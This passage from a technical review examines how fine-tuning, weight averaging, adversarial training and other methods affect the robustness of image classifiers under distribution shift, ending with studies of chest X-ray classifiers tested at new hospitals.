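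For the manufacturer, this makes the contents of the pretraining data part of the evidence. A good result at a new hospital is weaker evidence about the next one if the pretraining set included slides from similar laboratories. Testing on slides made after pretraining ended would not solve this. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) tested forecasting models only on data from after their training, and the largest advantage still appeared in the domain that made up most of one model's pretraining data. It concludes that benchmarks have to hold out whole domains, which is possible only if developers disclose what they trained on. Even that may not be enough for large vision-language models. *OODBench* (2026) argues that the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data is no longer well defined for them.

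## Controlled experiments: how fine-tuning gains and loses robustness

Laboratories that download a robust pretrained model usually fine-tune it on their own labelled data, which can make it less robust. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet. This raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2% but lowered its average accuracy on five shifted datasets from 73.4% to 68.6%.

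### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain this loss with a two-layer linear network. The encoder is a matrix $B$ that turns an input $x$ into features $Bx$, and the last layer $v$ turns the features into a prediction $v^\top Bx$. Let the rows of $X$ be the training inputs and $Y$ the correct outputs. With squared error, the gradient for the encoder is

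$$\nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X.$$

Each row of this gradient is a linear combination of training inputs, so gradient steps change the encoder only in directions those inputs span. For any direction $u$ perpendicular to all the training inputs, $Xu = 0$ and the features $Bu$ keep their pretrained values.

A small example shows why this is harmful. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, the correct output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, and pretraining has produced the ideal feature, $x_1 + x_2$. In the fine-tuning data, $x_2$ is always 0, like a stain colour that the source hospitals never produce. Linear probing only has to learn the multiplier $v = 2$, which is correct for every input.

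Full fine-tuning changes both $v$ and the encoder's weight $b$ on $x_1$, while the weight on $x_2$ stays at 1. If $v$ starts at 0 and the steps are very small, $b^2 - v^2$ keeps its initial value of 1. Training stops when $vb = 2$, at $v \approx 1.25$ and $b \approx 1.60$. The network now computes $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$, which fits the training data perfectly but underestimates the effect of $x_2$, whose true weight is 2, by more than a third. Stopping early would make this worse, because $v$ climbs from 0 to 1.25 during training.

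Kumar and colleagues' main theorem extends this to many dimensions. With $k$ features, the target error of the fine-tuned network satisfies, at every moment of training,

$$\sqrt{L_T} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right).$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how much the target inputs vary in the direction where they vary least, and $\theta$ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the directions missing from the training data. The correct weights are $w_\star$, $\epsilon$ is the error in the pretrained features, and $\varphi$ measures how far the initial last layer is from the correct one. A random last layer usually makes $\varphi$ large. As $\epsilon$ goes to 0, linear probing's target error becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. On the source,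 fine-tuning has the lower error because it can correct slightly wrong features for the training data and linear probing can't.

The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to start with a better last layer. *LP-FT* first fits a linear probe and then fine-tunes the whole network. In the small example, the probe already has $v = 2$, so there is no error left and fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues' proof that LP-FT works covers only perfect features, where the probe alone would be enough. For imperfect features, the evidence is experimental.

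### Ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on ten shifts, starting from networks pretrained with CLIP or with label-free methods such as MoCo. They chose the learning rate and when to stop training using source validation data, and used the shifted data only for testing. The table shows some of the results.

| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
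| CIFAR-10.1, a close imitation of CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| STL, photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| New subtypes of 17 animal classes | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Photographs, clip art and paintings, after training on sketches | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Satellite images of Africa and Europe, after North America | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| Average over all ten shifts | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
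| Average on the source data | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose makers tried to reproduce the original data. Three datasets accounted for nearly 90% of linear probing's average lead: the sketches in the table, an ImageNet variant made up of artistic renditions, and another made up of photographs that an ordinary network had misclassified. For the sketches, fine-tuning was also 4.9 points worse on the source data. The sketch training set has only about 20,000 images, so ordinary overfitting may explain part of the gap.

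The theory predicts that fine-tuning moves the features of source images more than those of shifted images. On the animal classes it did, but the average distances were close, at 0.0188 and 0.0167. In real networks, fine-tuning evidently changes the new directions too. The prediction about the last layer was better supported, as LP-FT moved both sets of features nearly 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning with early stopping still did worse than linear probing, averaging 61.3% compared with 67.1%, even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test labels to choose when to stop.

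Fine-tuning does better than linear probing when the pretrained features are worse. With an older version of MoCo, fine-tuning reached 71% on the new animal subtypes and linear probing 66%. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports similar gains on tissue slides. Before fine-tuning, one pathology model's features grouped lymph node images by medical centre. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, these groups had an agreement of 0.46 with the centres and 0.00 with whether the tissue contained cancer, so there was little reason to preserve the features. After fine-tuning, agreement with the tissue's biological class was 0.67. Eight of the ten most robust models in the comparison were fine-tuned.

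### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tune in the ordinary way and then go part of the way back. Their method, *WiSE-FT*, takes the weights $\theta_0$ of the zero-shot model and $\theta_1$ of the fine-tuned one and uses

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than either of the originals.

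| CLIP model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Last layer, averaged with α = 0.5 | 83.7% | 75.9% |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Whole network, averaged with α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged network was more accurate than both of the networks it was averaged from, on ImageNet and on the shifts. On six further shifts, including new wildlife cameras and video frames, averaging raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lowered its source accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Averaging also helped on ordinary transfer tasks, reducing the error on CIFAR-10 from 1.4% to 0.7%.

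If fine-tuning changed only the last layer, averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models is the same as averaging their outputs. Suppose that on a sketch of a cat, the zero-shot model scores "cat" 5 and "dog" 1, while the fine-tuned model scores them 2 and 3. The averages are 3.5 and 2, so the combined model predicts "cat", as the more confident model did. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model was more confident on shifted data and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, which helps the combined model do well on both.

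For a whole network there is no such argument, since its output is not linear in its weights. Averaging two networks trained from different random starts typically gives one that does no better than chance. WiSE-FT works because fine-tuning starts from $\theta_0$ and ends close enough that accuracy stays high on the straight line between them. On ImageNet and the five shifts, accuracy for every $\alpha$ was at least

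$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{acc}(\theta_0) + \alpha\,\text{acc}(\theta_1).$$

Nobody has proved that this must hold.

The method also needs a starting model that can already do the task. Networks pretrained on ImageNet without captions have no zero-shot classifier, so *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) averages a linear-probed model with an LP-FT model instead. A weak zero-shot classifier may be a problem too. In tests with a smaller CLIP, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, report a score of 11.0 on new wildlife cameras for the zero-shot model, 35.6 after fine-tuning and 30.8 after averaging with $\alpha = 0.5$. Wortsman and colleagues had found a gain of 6.2 points on such images with their larger model. (The comparison is imperfect, since Morelli and colleagues took the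 35.6 from another paper.)

Averaging weights does not protect against adversarial attacks. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), CLIP's adversarial accuracy on ImageNet is 0% before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning and after WiSE-FT. But the idea does carry over to language models. *OPDArena* (2026) finds that moving a model partway back to its starting weights after supervised fine-tuning recovers accuracy on other tasks while keeping much of the gain. Models trained by reinforcement learning with checkable answers lost less accuracy on other tasks, and they did best when moved past their trained weights, further from the starting weights.

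### Limiting what fine-tuning can change

Instead of repairing the features afterwards, a trainer can restrict how far they move. Morelli and colleagues do this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a model's features as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Ideally, each entry stands for a recognizable concept. Theirs has 2,048 entries, of which 16 are active for any image. They train it on the zero-shot model, freeze it, and then fine-tune CLIP with an added penalty,

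$$\lambda_{\text{resid}}\,\lVert \Delta r - W_d\,\Delta s\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda_{\text{add}}\,\frac1p\sum_{k\ \text{inactive before}} |s_k|.$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the change in the image's features, $\Delta s$ is the change in its $p$ dictionary activations $s$, and $W_d$ is the matrix that turns activations back into features. The first term penalizes changes that the dictionary can't express, and the second penalizes switching on entries that were off. The model can still reweight entries that were already active. In one example, zero-shot CLIP labelled a pirate ship a schooner. The entries for schooners and pirate ships were both still active after fine-tuning, but the one for pirate ships was stronger.

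| Method | ImageNet | Average of four shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| CaRot | 83.1% | 63.7% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| StarFT | 82.9% | 64.4% |
| Plain penalty on changes in the features | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| Sparse-autoencoder penalty | 82.9% | 64.6% |

CaRot and StarFT fine-tune both of CLIP's encoders. The sparse-autoencoder method has the best average under shift, but it leads the plain penalty $\lambda\lVert\Delta r\rVert^2$ by only 0.1 points, the size of its standard deviation. On a larger CLIP model, StarFT was ahead by 0.2 points. Morelli and colleagues call the gains over the plain penalty marginal and recommend their method mainly because it shows which concepts have changed. Its clearest advantage was on the wildlife cameras, where it scored 38.1 and the plain penalty scored 34.7.

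Their measurements also suggest that robustness does not depend simply on how many of the original features survive. Ordinary fine-tuning kept 19% of the dictionary entries that had originally been active. WiSE-FT kept 43%, the plain penalty 67% and the sparse-autoencoder penalty 78%, yet these three methods are almost equally robust.

*LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) instead limits how the weights can change. It freezes each large weight matrix and trains a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. Comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning often use different learning rates, so Xia (2026) trained both at the same four rates in *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*. The study included 80 runs on satellite images and pet photographs. Xia then tested how well each model could still classify images from CIFAR-100, a benchmark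 with 100 classes, without training on it. Unadapted CLIP scores 60.2% on this test.

At its best learning rate for pets, LoRA reached 91.9% on pets and kept 51.9% on CIFAR-100. Full fine-tuning reached 91.2% and kept 5.0%. Averaging over all learning rates makes LoRA look better than it is, because at the lowest rate it barely learned the pets task (19.1%), which left little opportunity for forgetting. The same learning rate can also change the network by different amounts under the two methods. CIFAR-100 accuracy measures how much of CLIP's general ability survives, not how well the pet classifier handles unfamiliar photographs of pets. On shifted versions of the training task, *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) also finds the best trade-off with methods that train few parameters.

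Xia also measured *attention drift*, the change in how widely the network spreads its attention across image patches. Models whose attention stayed broad kept more of their CIFAR-100 accuracy, with a correlation of 0.61 for the satellite runs and 0.90 for the pet runs. Xia treats attention drift as a symptom rather than a cause, and a later experiment supports that caution. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) directly altered the attention structure of vision transformers, by up to half the difference between its distilled and fine-tuned models, but this did not produce a corresponding change in robustness.

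### Correcting the worst errors without group labels

Retraining the last layer on balanced groups repairs a classifier that relies on the background, but someone has to label the groups. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, use the classifier's own errors instead. Their method, MARLA, takes an ERM-trained network with a frozen encoder $e$ and a held-out part of the training data, and weights each example by

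$$\mu_i \propto \exp\big(\gamma(1-p_i)\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives the true label. With $\gamma = 4$, an example at 10% counts about 25 times as much as one at 90%. MARLA then finds the $k$ directions $V_k$ in which the weighted features vary most, and learns a correction to the class scores $f(x)$ that uses only those directions:

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f(x) + A^\top V_k^\top e(x).$$

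Only the small matrix $A$ is trainable. With no group labels at any stage, worst-group accuracy rose from 69.1% to 90.1% on Waterbirds, from 57.6% to 82.8% on CelebA and from 41.7% to 75.3% on chest X-rays. MARLA had the best worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. Restricting training to a few directions matters, since retraining the whole last layer with the same weights gave only 82.0% on Waterbirds and 56.4% on the X-rays.

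Like Group DRO, MARLA addresses only shifts among groups in the training data. Gourabathina and colleagues point out that for MARLA to work, the errors have to appear in the held-out data and be concentrated in a few directions, and that correcting the last layer can't supply features the encoder lacks.

### Training on many spurious correlations

MARLA corrects the spurious correlations that one classifier has picked up. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested whether a model could learn to resist them in general, using vision-language models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. They began with 11,225 questions, out of 55,911, that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human annotators picked out the errors that seemed to come from a misleading feature, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene. For each of the 194 errors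 that remained, an image generator made ten pictures with the feature and ten without. Yang and colleagues kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

They then fine-tuned two models on some of these correlations and tested them on others.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama, unseen correlations | Qwen, unseen correlations | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, ordinary questions |
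|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Original misleading pictures | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Generated misleading pictures | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Generated misleading pictures and ordinary ones | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |
| Ordinary pictures | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |

Training on generated pictures roughly doubled accuracy on correlations that the models had never trained on, but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Mixing in ordinary pictures reduced both the gain and the loss. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general skill, attending to the whole scene, and that they normally depend on shortcuts for part of their accuracy. The models could also have learned to distrust the obvious answer, because it is wrong in every misleading training picture. That would raise accuracy on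 this benchmark and lower it everywhere else.

On these figures, fine-tuning on the generated pictures raises overall accuracy only if misleading pictures make up more than about 30% of questions for Llama, or 24% for Qwen. In the original benchmarks, the 194 confirmed cases were about one question in 300. That count includes only errors by GPT-4o that passed two rounds of screening, so the true share is higher, but it would have to be about 70 times higher for fine-tuning to raise overall accuracy even for Qwen.

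### Choosing the settings

Nearly all of these methods have a setting that trades source accuracy against robustness, and source data are a poor guide to choosing it. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP at two learning rates, accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift.

| Method | What sets the trade-off | How the researchers chose it |
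|---|---|---|
| LP-FT | Learning rate, stopping time | Source validation data |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | α | Fixed in advance |
| WiSE-FT, "optimal α" | α | Test results, separately for each reported figure |
| Sparse-autoencoder penalty | Strength λ | A search, with results shown on the shifted test sets |
| MARLA | k and γ | Validation data with no, some or all group labels |

Choosing a setting by its results on shifted data requires target labels, which the manufacturer doesn't have. A result obtained this way therefore shows that a robust setting exists, but not that anyone could have found it beforehand. The result may also hold only for the shifts used to choose the setting.

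This matters little for WiSE-FT, because the optimal $\alpha$ raises average accuracy under shift by only half a point over the fixed value of 0.5. However, Wortsman and colleagues recommended 0.5 after seeing how it did on many of these datasets. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) chooses $\alpha$ by source validation accuracy alone, and averaging still raises its accuracy under shift slightly, from 63.2% to 63.5%.

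Whether the sparse-autoencoder penalty beats WiSE-FT under shift depends on which setting is chosen. The setting with the best ImageNet accuracy in the search, 83.2%, averages 64.3% under shift, just below WiSE-FT. The penalty beats WiSE-FT only at stronger settings, which someone looking at ImageNet alone would have no reason to choose.

The effect can be far larger. AFR, an earlier method that reweights the data used to train the last layer, doesn't use group labels for training, but researchers usually tune it with them. On records of heart patients, Gourabathina and colleagues measured its worst-group accuracy at 87.6% when they tuned it with labels for every group and 52.7% without any, compared with 93.3% for ordinary training.

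## Controlled experiments: does adversarial training help transfer and natural robustness?

Fine-tuning methods can only preserve what the encoder learned in pretraining. Another option could be to start with an encoder pretrained differently, for example with adversarial training. Researchers developed adversarial training to defend against attackers, but it might also produce features that work on new tasks and in new domains.

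### What adversarial training optimizes

For almost any image that a neural network classifies correctly, some tiny change will make the network get it wrong. Random noise, however, must be very strong to fool most networks, as Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) note in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*. Adversarial training therefore looks for the most damaging change to each training image, within a size limit $\varepsilon$, and trains on the altered copy.

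To find such a change, the trainer computes how the loss depends on each pixel, moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss, shrinks the total change if it exceeds $\varepsilon$, and repeats. With three steps per image, training takes roughly four times as much computation as usual.

Two limits are common. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 lets every colour value move by up to 4 of the 255 brightness steps. An $\ell_2$ limit restricts the square root of the summed squared changes, so an attacker can make many small changes or a few large ones. A 224 by 224 ImageNet picture has three colour values per pixel, so a change of $\ell_2$ size 3, spread evenly, moves each value by about two brightness steps.

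Group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst group of images, whereas adversarial training minimizes the average loss after making the worst small change to each image. With adversarial training on Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land would still make up about 1% of the training images. The permitted changes are also too small to turn a forest into a lake, so the objective does little to discourage a network from using the background.

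### Less accurate on ImageNet, often better elsewhere

Adversarial training lowers ImageNet accuracy, and Kornblith and colleagues had found that less accurate ImageNet networks transfer worse. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested whether adversarially trained networks also transfer worse. They trained four networks of different sizes, with $\ell_2$ limits on the adversarial perturbations ranging from 0.01 to 5, and transferred them to 12 datasets. With the best network and limit for each dataset, a linear classifier on frozen features averaged 73.6%, compared with 68.5% for the best ordinary networks. When the whole network was fine-tuned, the adversarially trained networks averaged 87.3% and the ordinary ones 86.6%.

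CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 account for more than half of the gain on frozen features. The next table shows how one network, ResNet-50, performed at different limits.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet itself | 75.8% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 62.8% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 91.1% | 92.9% | 94.8% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.9% | 74.2% | 77.1% | 79.4% | 78.2% |
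| Aircraft models | 37.3% | 41.6% | 41.8% | 39.3% | 37.7% |
| Food | 65.5% | 64.2% | 62.9% | 58.9% | 55.8% |
| Bird species | 48.4% | 47.5% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 31.0% |

Some of the gains on the other datasets may have little to do with robustness. At a limit of 0.01, the widest network improved from 65.0% to 69.3% on food and from 45.5% to 50.7% on birds. But a perturbation of that size, spread evenly over an image, changes each colour value by less than a hundredth of a brightness step. None of the three narrower networks improved by as much as one percentage point. Some other difference between the training runs seems a more likely cause.

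The CIFAR gains are too large and consistent for that explanation. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so they become blurry when enlarged to ImageNet size. Salman and colleagues suspected that this mattered, because a network trained to ignore changes smaller than $\varepsilon$ can't use details that small to tell classes apart. They shrank the images in all the datasets to 32 pixels and enlarged them again. On the blurred bird images, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 13.9% with ordinary training to 23.0% with adversarial training at $\varepsilon = 3$, which had lowered its accuracy by 11 points on the sharp bird images. On the blurred food images, its accuracy rose from 36.5% to 46.5%.

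Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, reached a similar conclusion by fine-tuning 14,400 networks on 100 to 25,600 images from six datasets. Their best adversarially trained network, with an $\ell_2$ limit of 3, beat the ordinary one on all six, especially when target images were few. With 3,200 images from CIFAR-10, it led by about 5 points. But all six datasets, which include house numbers and handwritten characters, consist of small images that had to be enlarged. Training with random noise of the same $\ell_2$ size also helped, though less.

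ImageNet accuracy still matters among networks trained with the same limit. Salman and colleagues trained six architectures at $\varepsilon = 3$, with ImageNet accuracies from 41% to 66%, and the more accurate ones transferred better to CIFAR-10 ($R^2 = 0.97$). Raising the limit therefore has a drawback as well as a benefit. The best setting depends on the target, and searching for it requires target labels.

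### Regularization as the explanation

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, argue that the benefit comes from *regularization*, meaning any restriction on what the encoder can learn. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of encoders that a training method can produce. For an encoder $f$ from this set with source-trained last layer $g_S$, they define the relative transfer loss as the target loss after refitting the last layer, minus the source loss. They prove that

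$$\min_g R_T(g\circ f) - R_S(g_S\circ f)\;\le\;\sup_{f'\in\mathcal{F}}\Big|\min_g R_S(g\circ f')-\min_g R_T(g\circ f')\Big|.$$

The right-hand side is the largest gap between source and target that any encoder in the set can have. Stronger regularization leaves fewer encoders in the set, so this gap can shrink but not grow. Under certain conditions, adversarial training also shrinks the set, which would explain why it helps.

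However, a small gap between domains does not guarantee a low target loss. An encoder that gives every image the same features is useless, yet it has almost no gap if chance performance is equal in both domains. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that regularization can raise the source loss, but their main experiments also use a relative measure, the change in target accuracy minus the change in source accuracy. By that measure, Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 transfers better to bird species with adversarial training at $\varepsilon = 5$ than with ordinary training, even though its accuracy on birds is 17.4 points lower, because its accuracy on ImageNet falls by 19.7 points.

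With that caveat, Xu and colleagues' experiments separate transfer from adversarial robustness. They transferred networks from CIFAR-10 to house numbers and from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, retraining only the last layer. In one experiment, they forced the last layer to have large weights during source training, so that the encoder learned to produce small features. Relative transfer rose as adversarial accuracy fell, with a correlation of about −0.9 between them. Strong penalties on the encoder's weights had the same effects. They also report that simple regularization sometimes beat adversarial training on target accuracy itself.

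In another experiment, they trained on ImageNet pictures that they had blurred, or shrunk and enlarged again. This improved relative transfer to CIFAR-10 while adversarial accuracy fell, so a network can do better on CIFAR-10 relative to ImageNet without becoming harder to attack. The result is weaker evidence that regularization in general improves transfer, because blurring also makes the ImageNet pictures look more like those in CIFAR-10. Rotating or shifting the training images, which doesn't meet their conditions for acting as regularization, had no clear effect on transfer.

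### Noise, fog and contrast

If adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail, it should help with some natural shifts and hurt with others. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested this on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training improved accuracy on every kind of noise and many kinds of blur, but lowered it on fog and contrast changes. On the most severe contrast change, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3%.

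Yin and colleagues explain these results in terms of spatial frequency. High frequencies are differences between neighbouring pixels, and low frequencies are gradual changes across the whole picture. Noise changes the high frequencies more than fog and contrast do. When the researchers added noise of a fixed size at chosen frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one at the lowest frequencies, but far more at high ones. Filtering out high frequencies before images reached the network also improved accuracy on noise and blur and lowered it on fog and contrast.

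Frequency alone doesn't explain robustness, since training on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog lowered accuracy on the most severe fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. AutoAugment, a varied set of image alterations that its designers chose to raise ordinary accuracy, improved robustness to nearly all of these corruptions with fewer drawbacks.

Some later results are more favourable. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit for audio and cites earlier studies that found benefits under other shifts. Results also depend on the training method. *Generalist++* (2025), which combines several learners into one, reached 77.8% accuracy on severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 75.2% for plain adversarial training.

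### When the background changes

Adversarial training can also make a classifier rely more on spurious features. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) explains why using a linear model with weights $\theta$. An attack of size $\varepsilon$ can shift the model's prediction by at most $\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$, where $q = 2$ for $\ell_2$ attacks and $q = 1$ for $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

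Suppose a linear classifier has one feature for the bird and one for the background, and the two are nearly equal in the training data. With a weight of 1 on the bird feature, an $\ell_2$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ can shift the prediction by $\varepsilon$. Weights of ½ on each feature give almost the same predictions but reduce the shift to $0.71\varepsilon$, so $\ell_2$ adversarial training favours using the background. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ can shift the prediction by $\varepsilon$ in both cases, so splitting the weight doesn't help. But if the background feature varies three times as much as the bird feature, a weight of ⅓ on the background alone gives almost the same predictions and reduces the shift to $0.33\varepsilon$ under either attack.

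Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, half with an $\ell_2$ limit and half with an $\ell_\infty$ limit. They fitted a new last layer to Waterbirds and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. The gap was larger than for the corresponding ordinary network in all ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks. On another dataset, they replaced each background with one from a random class instead of the object's own class. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and one trained with an $\ell_2$ limit of 5 lost 18.9%. The loss of fine detail may contribute alongside the mechanism in the linear model, since a network that has become poor at recognizing birds can improve its accuracy more by using the background.

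Their evidence from real photographs is weaker. Adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet, where backgrounds and viewpoints are unusual, but about the same share on corrupted ImageNet images, where the background still matches the object. But a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean lower effective robustness. Networks on the straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 all have the same effective robustness, yet one with 76% ImageNet accuracy keeps 84% of it and one with 56% keeps 75%.

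The harm also depends on the data. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied linear classifiers on artificial data with one reliable and one spurious feature, and tested them on data where the spurious feature was useless. Both kinds of adversarial change lowered test accuracy when the spurious correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate by class. Small $\ell_\infty$ changes often raised accuracy when the correlation was moderate, and could also raise it under a strong correlation if the reliable feature was easier to separate. This rule is harder to apply to real images, because nobody has a good way to compare how separable their features are, such as a bird and a lake.

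### One property or several

For nearly any pair of the three properties (transfer, natural robustness and adversarial robustness), one can improve while the other gets worse. Blurring the training images improved relative transfer but reduced adversarial accuracy. Adversarial training raised adversarial accuracy but made networks worse on fog. Zero-shot CLIP, a large pretrained model, does unusually well on sketches and artworks but has almost no adversarial accuracy, and a method that defends it against attacks made it much worse on ordinary noise and blur.

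Adversarial robustness, transfer performance and natural robustness are better treated as separate properties that sometimes have a common cause. A classifier that ignores fine detail is harder to fool with small perturbations and more accurate on noisy or blurry images. But it is less accurate when the classes differ in fine detail, as bird species do, and it is no better protected against coarse changes, such as fog or a different background.

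This is not encouraging for the tumour detector. A new stain changes the colour of whole slides, which is more like a change in contrast than noise, and grading a tumour may depend on the fine texture of its nuclei. A laboratory could still try an adversarially trained encoder with a small $\varepsilon$, but it would have to test the encoder on slides from another hospital, because accuracy under attack would be a poor predictor of accuracy there.

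## Deployed classifiers: what happens when the data change in use

Medical researchers often test classifiers, including products already in daily use, at new hospitals. They usually report the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on how common the disease is, so label shift alone can't lower it.

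### X-rays that reveal their hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They tested the networks on new images from these hospitals and from a third system in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's.

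| Training data | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both together | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The 0.931 in the last row is misleading, so the fall to 0.815 is weak evidence of a failure in Indiana. The same network scored only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested at its two training hospitals separately. About 91% of the pneumonia images in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH, so a rule that ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. Networks can easily learn such a rule. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images from these two.

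To isolate the effect, they built training sets in which 5% of patients always had pneumonia but the split of those cases between hospitals varied. With equal pneumonia rates at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled data and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it was 0.899 on pooled data and 0.641 in Indiana. The inflated score on pooled data is well established, but the drop in Indiana is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

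Training at a single hospital wouldn't necessarily remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could always tell whether a portable X-ray was taken on the wards or in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted.

Zech and colleagues could not work out how much each difference between the hospitals contributed. Mount Sinai's patients were often too ill to leave the ward, while Indiana's were all outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels also included pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. The inputs, the class frequencies and the labelling rule therefore all differed.

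### Fairness corrections at new hospitals

A classifier can keep its average accuracy at a new hospital and still become worse for some patients. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They measured the *fairness gap*, the difference between two patient groups in the rate of the more harmful error, usually a missed disease.

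In Boston, classifiers trained in the ordinary way missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and domain-adversarial training (DANN), applied to demographic groups instead of hospitals, closed that gap with little loss of AUC.

The corrections did not reliably carry over. Networks with a higher AUC in Boston also had a higher AUC elsewhere, but in five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, networks with smaller fairness gaps in Boston had larger ones elsewhere. In three more, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere were positively but weakly correlated.

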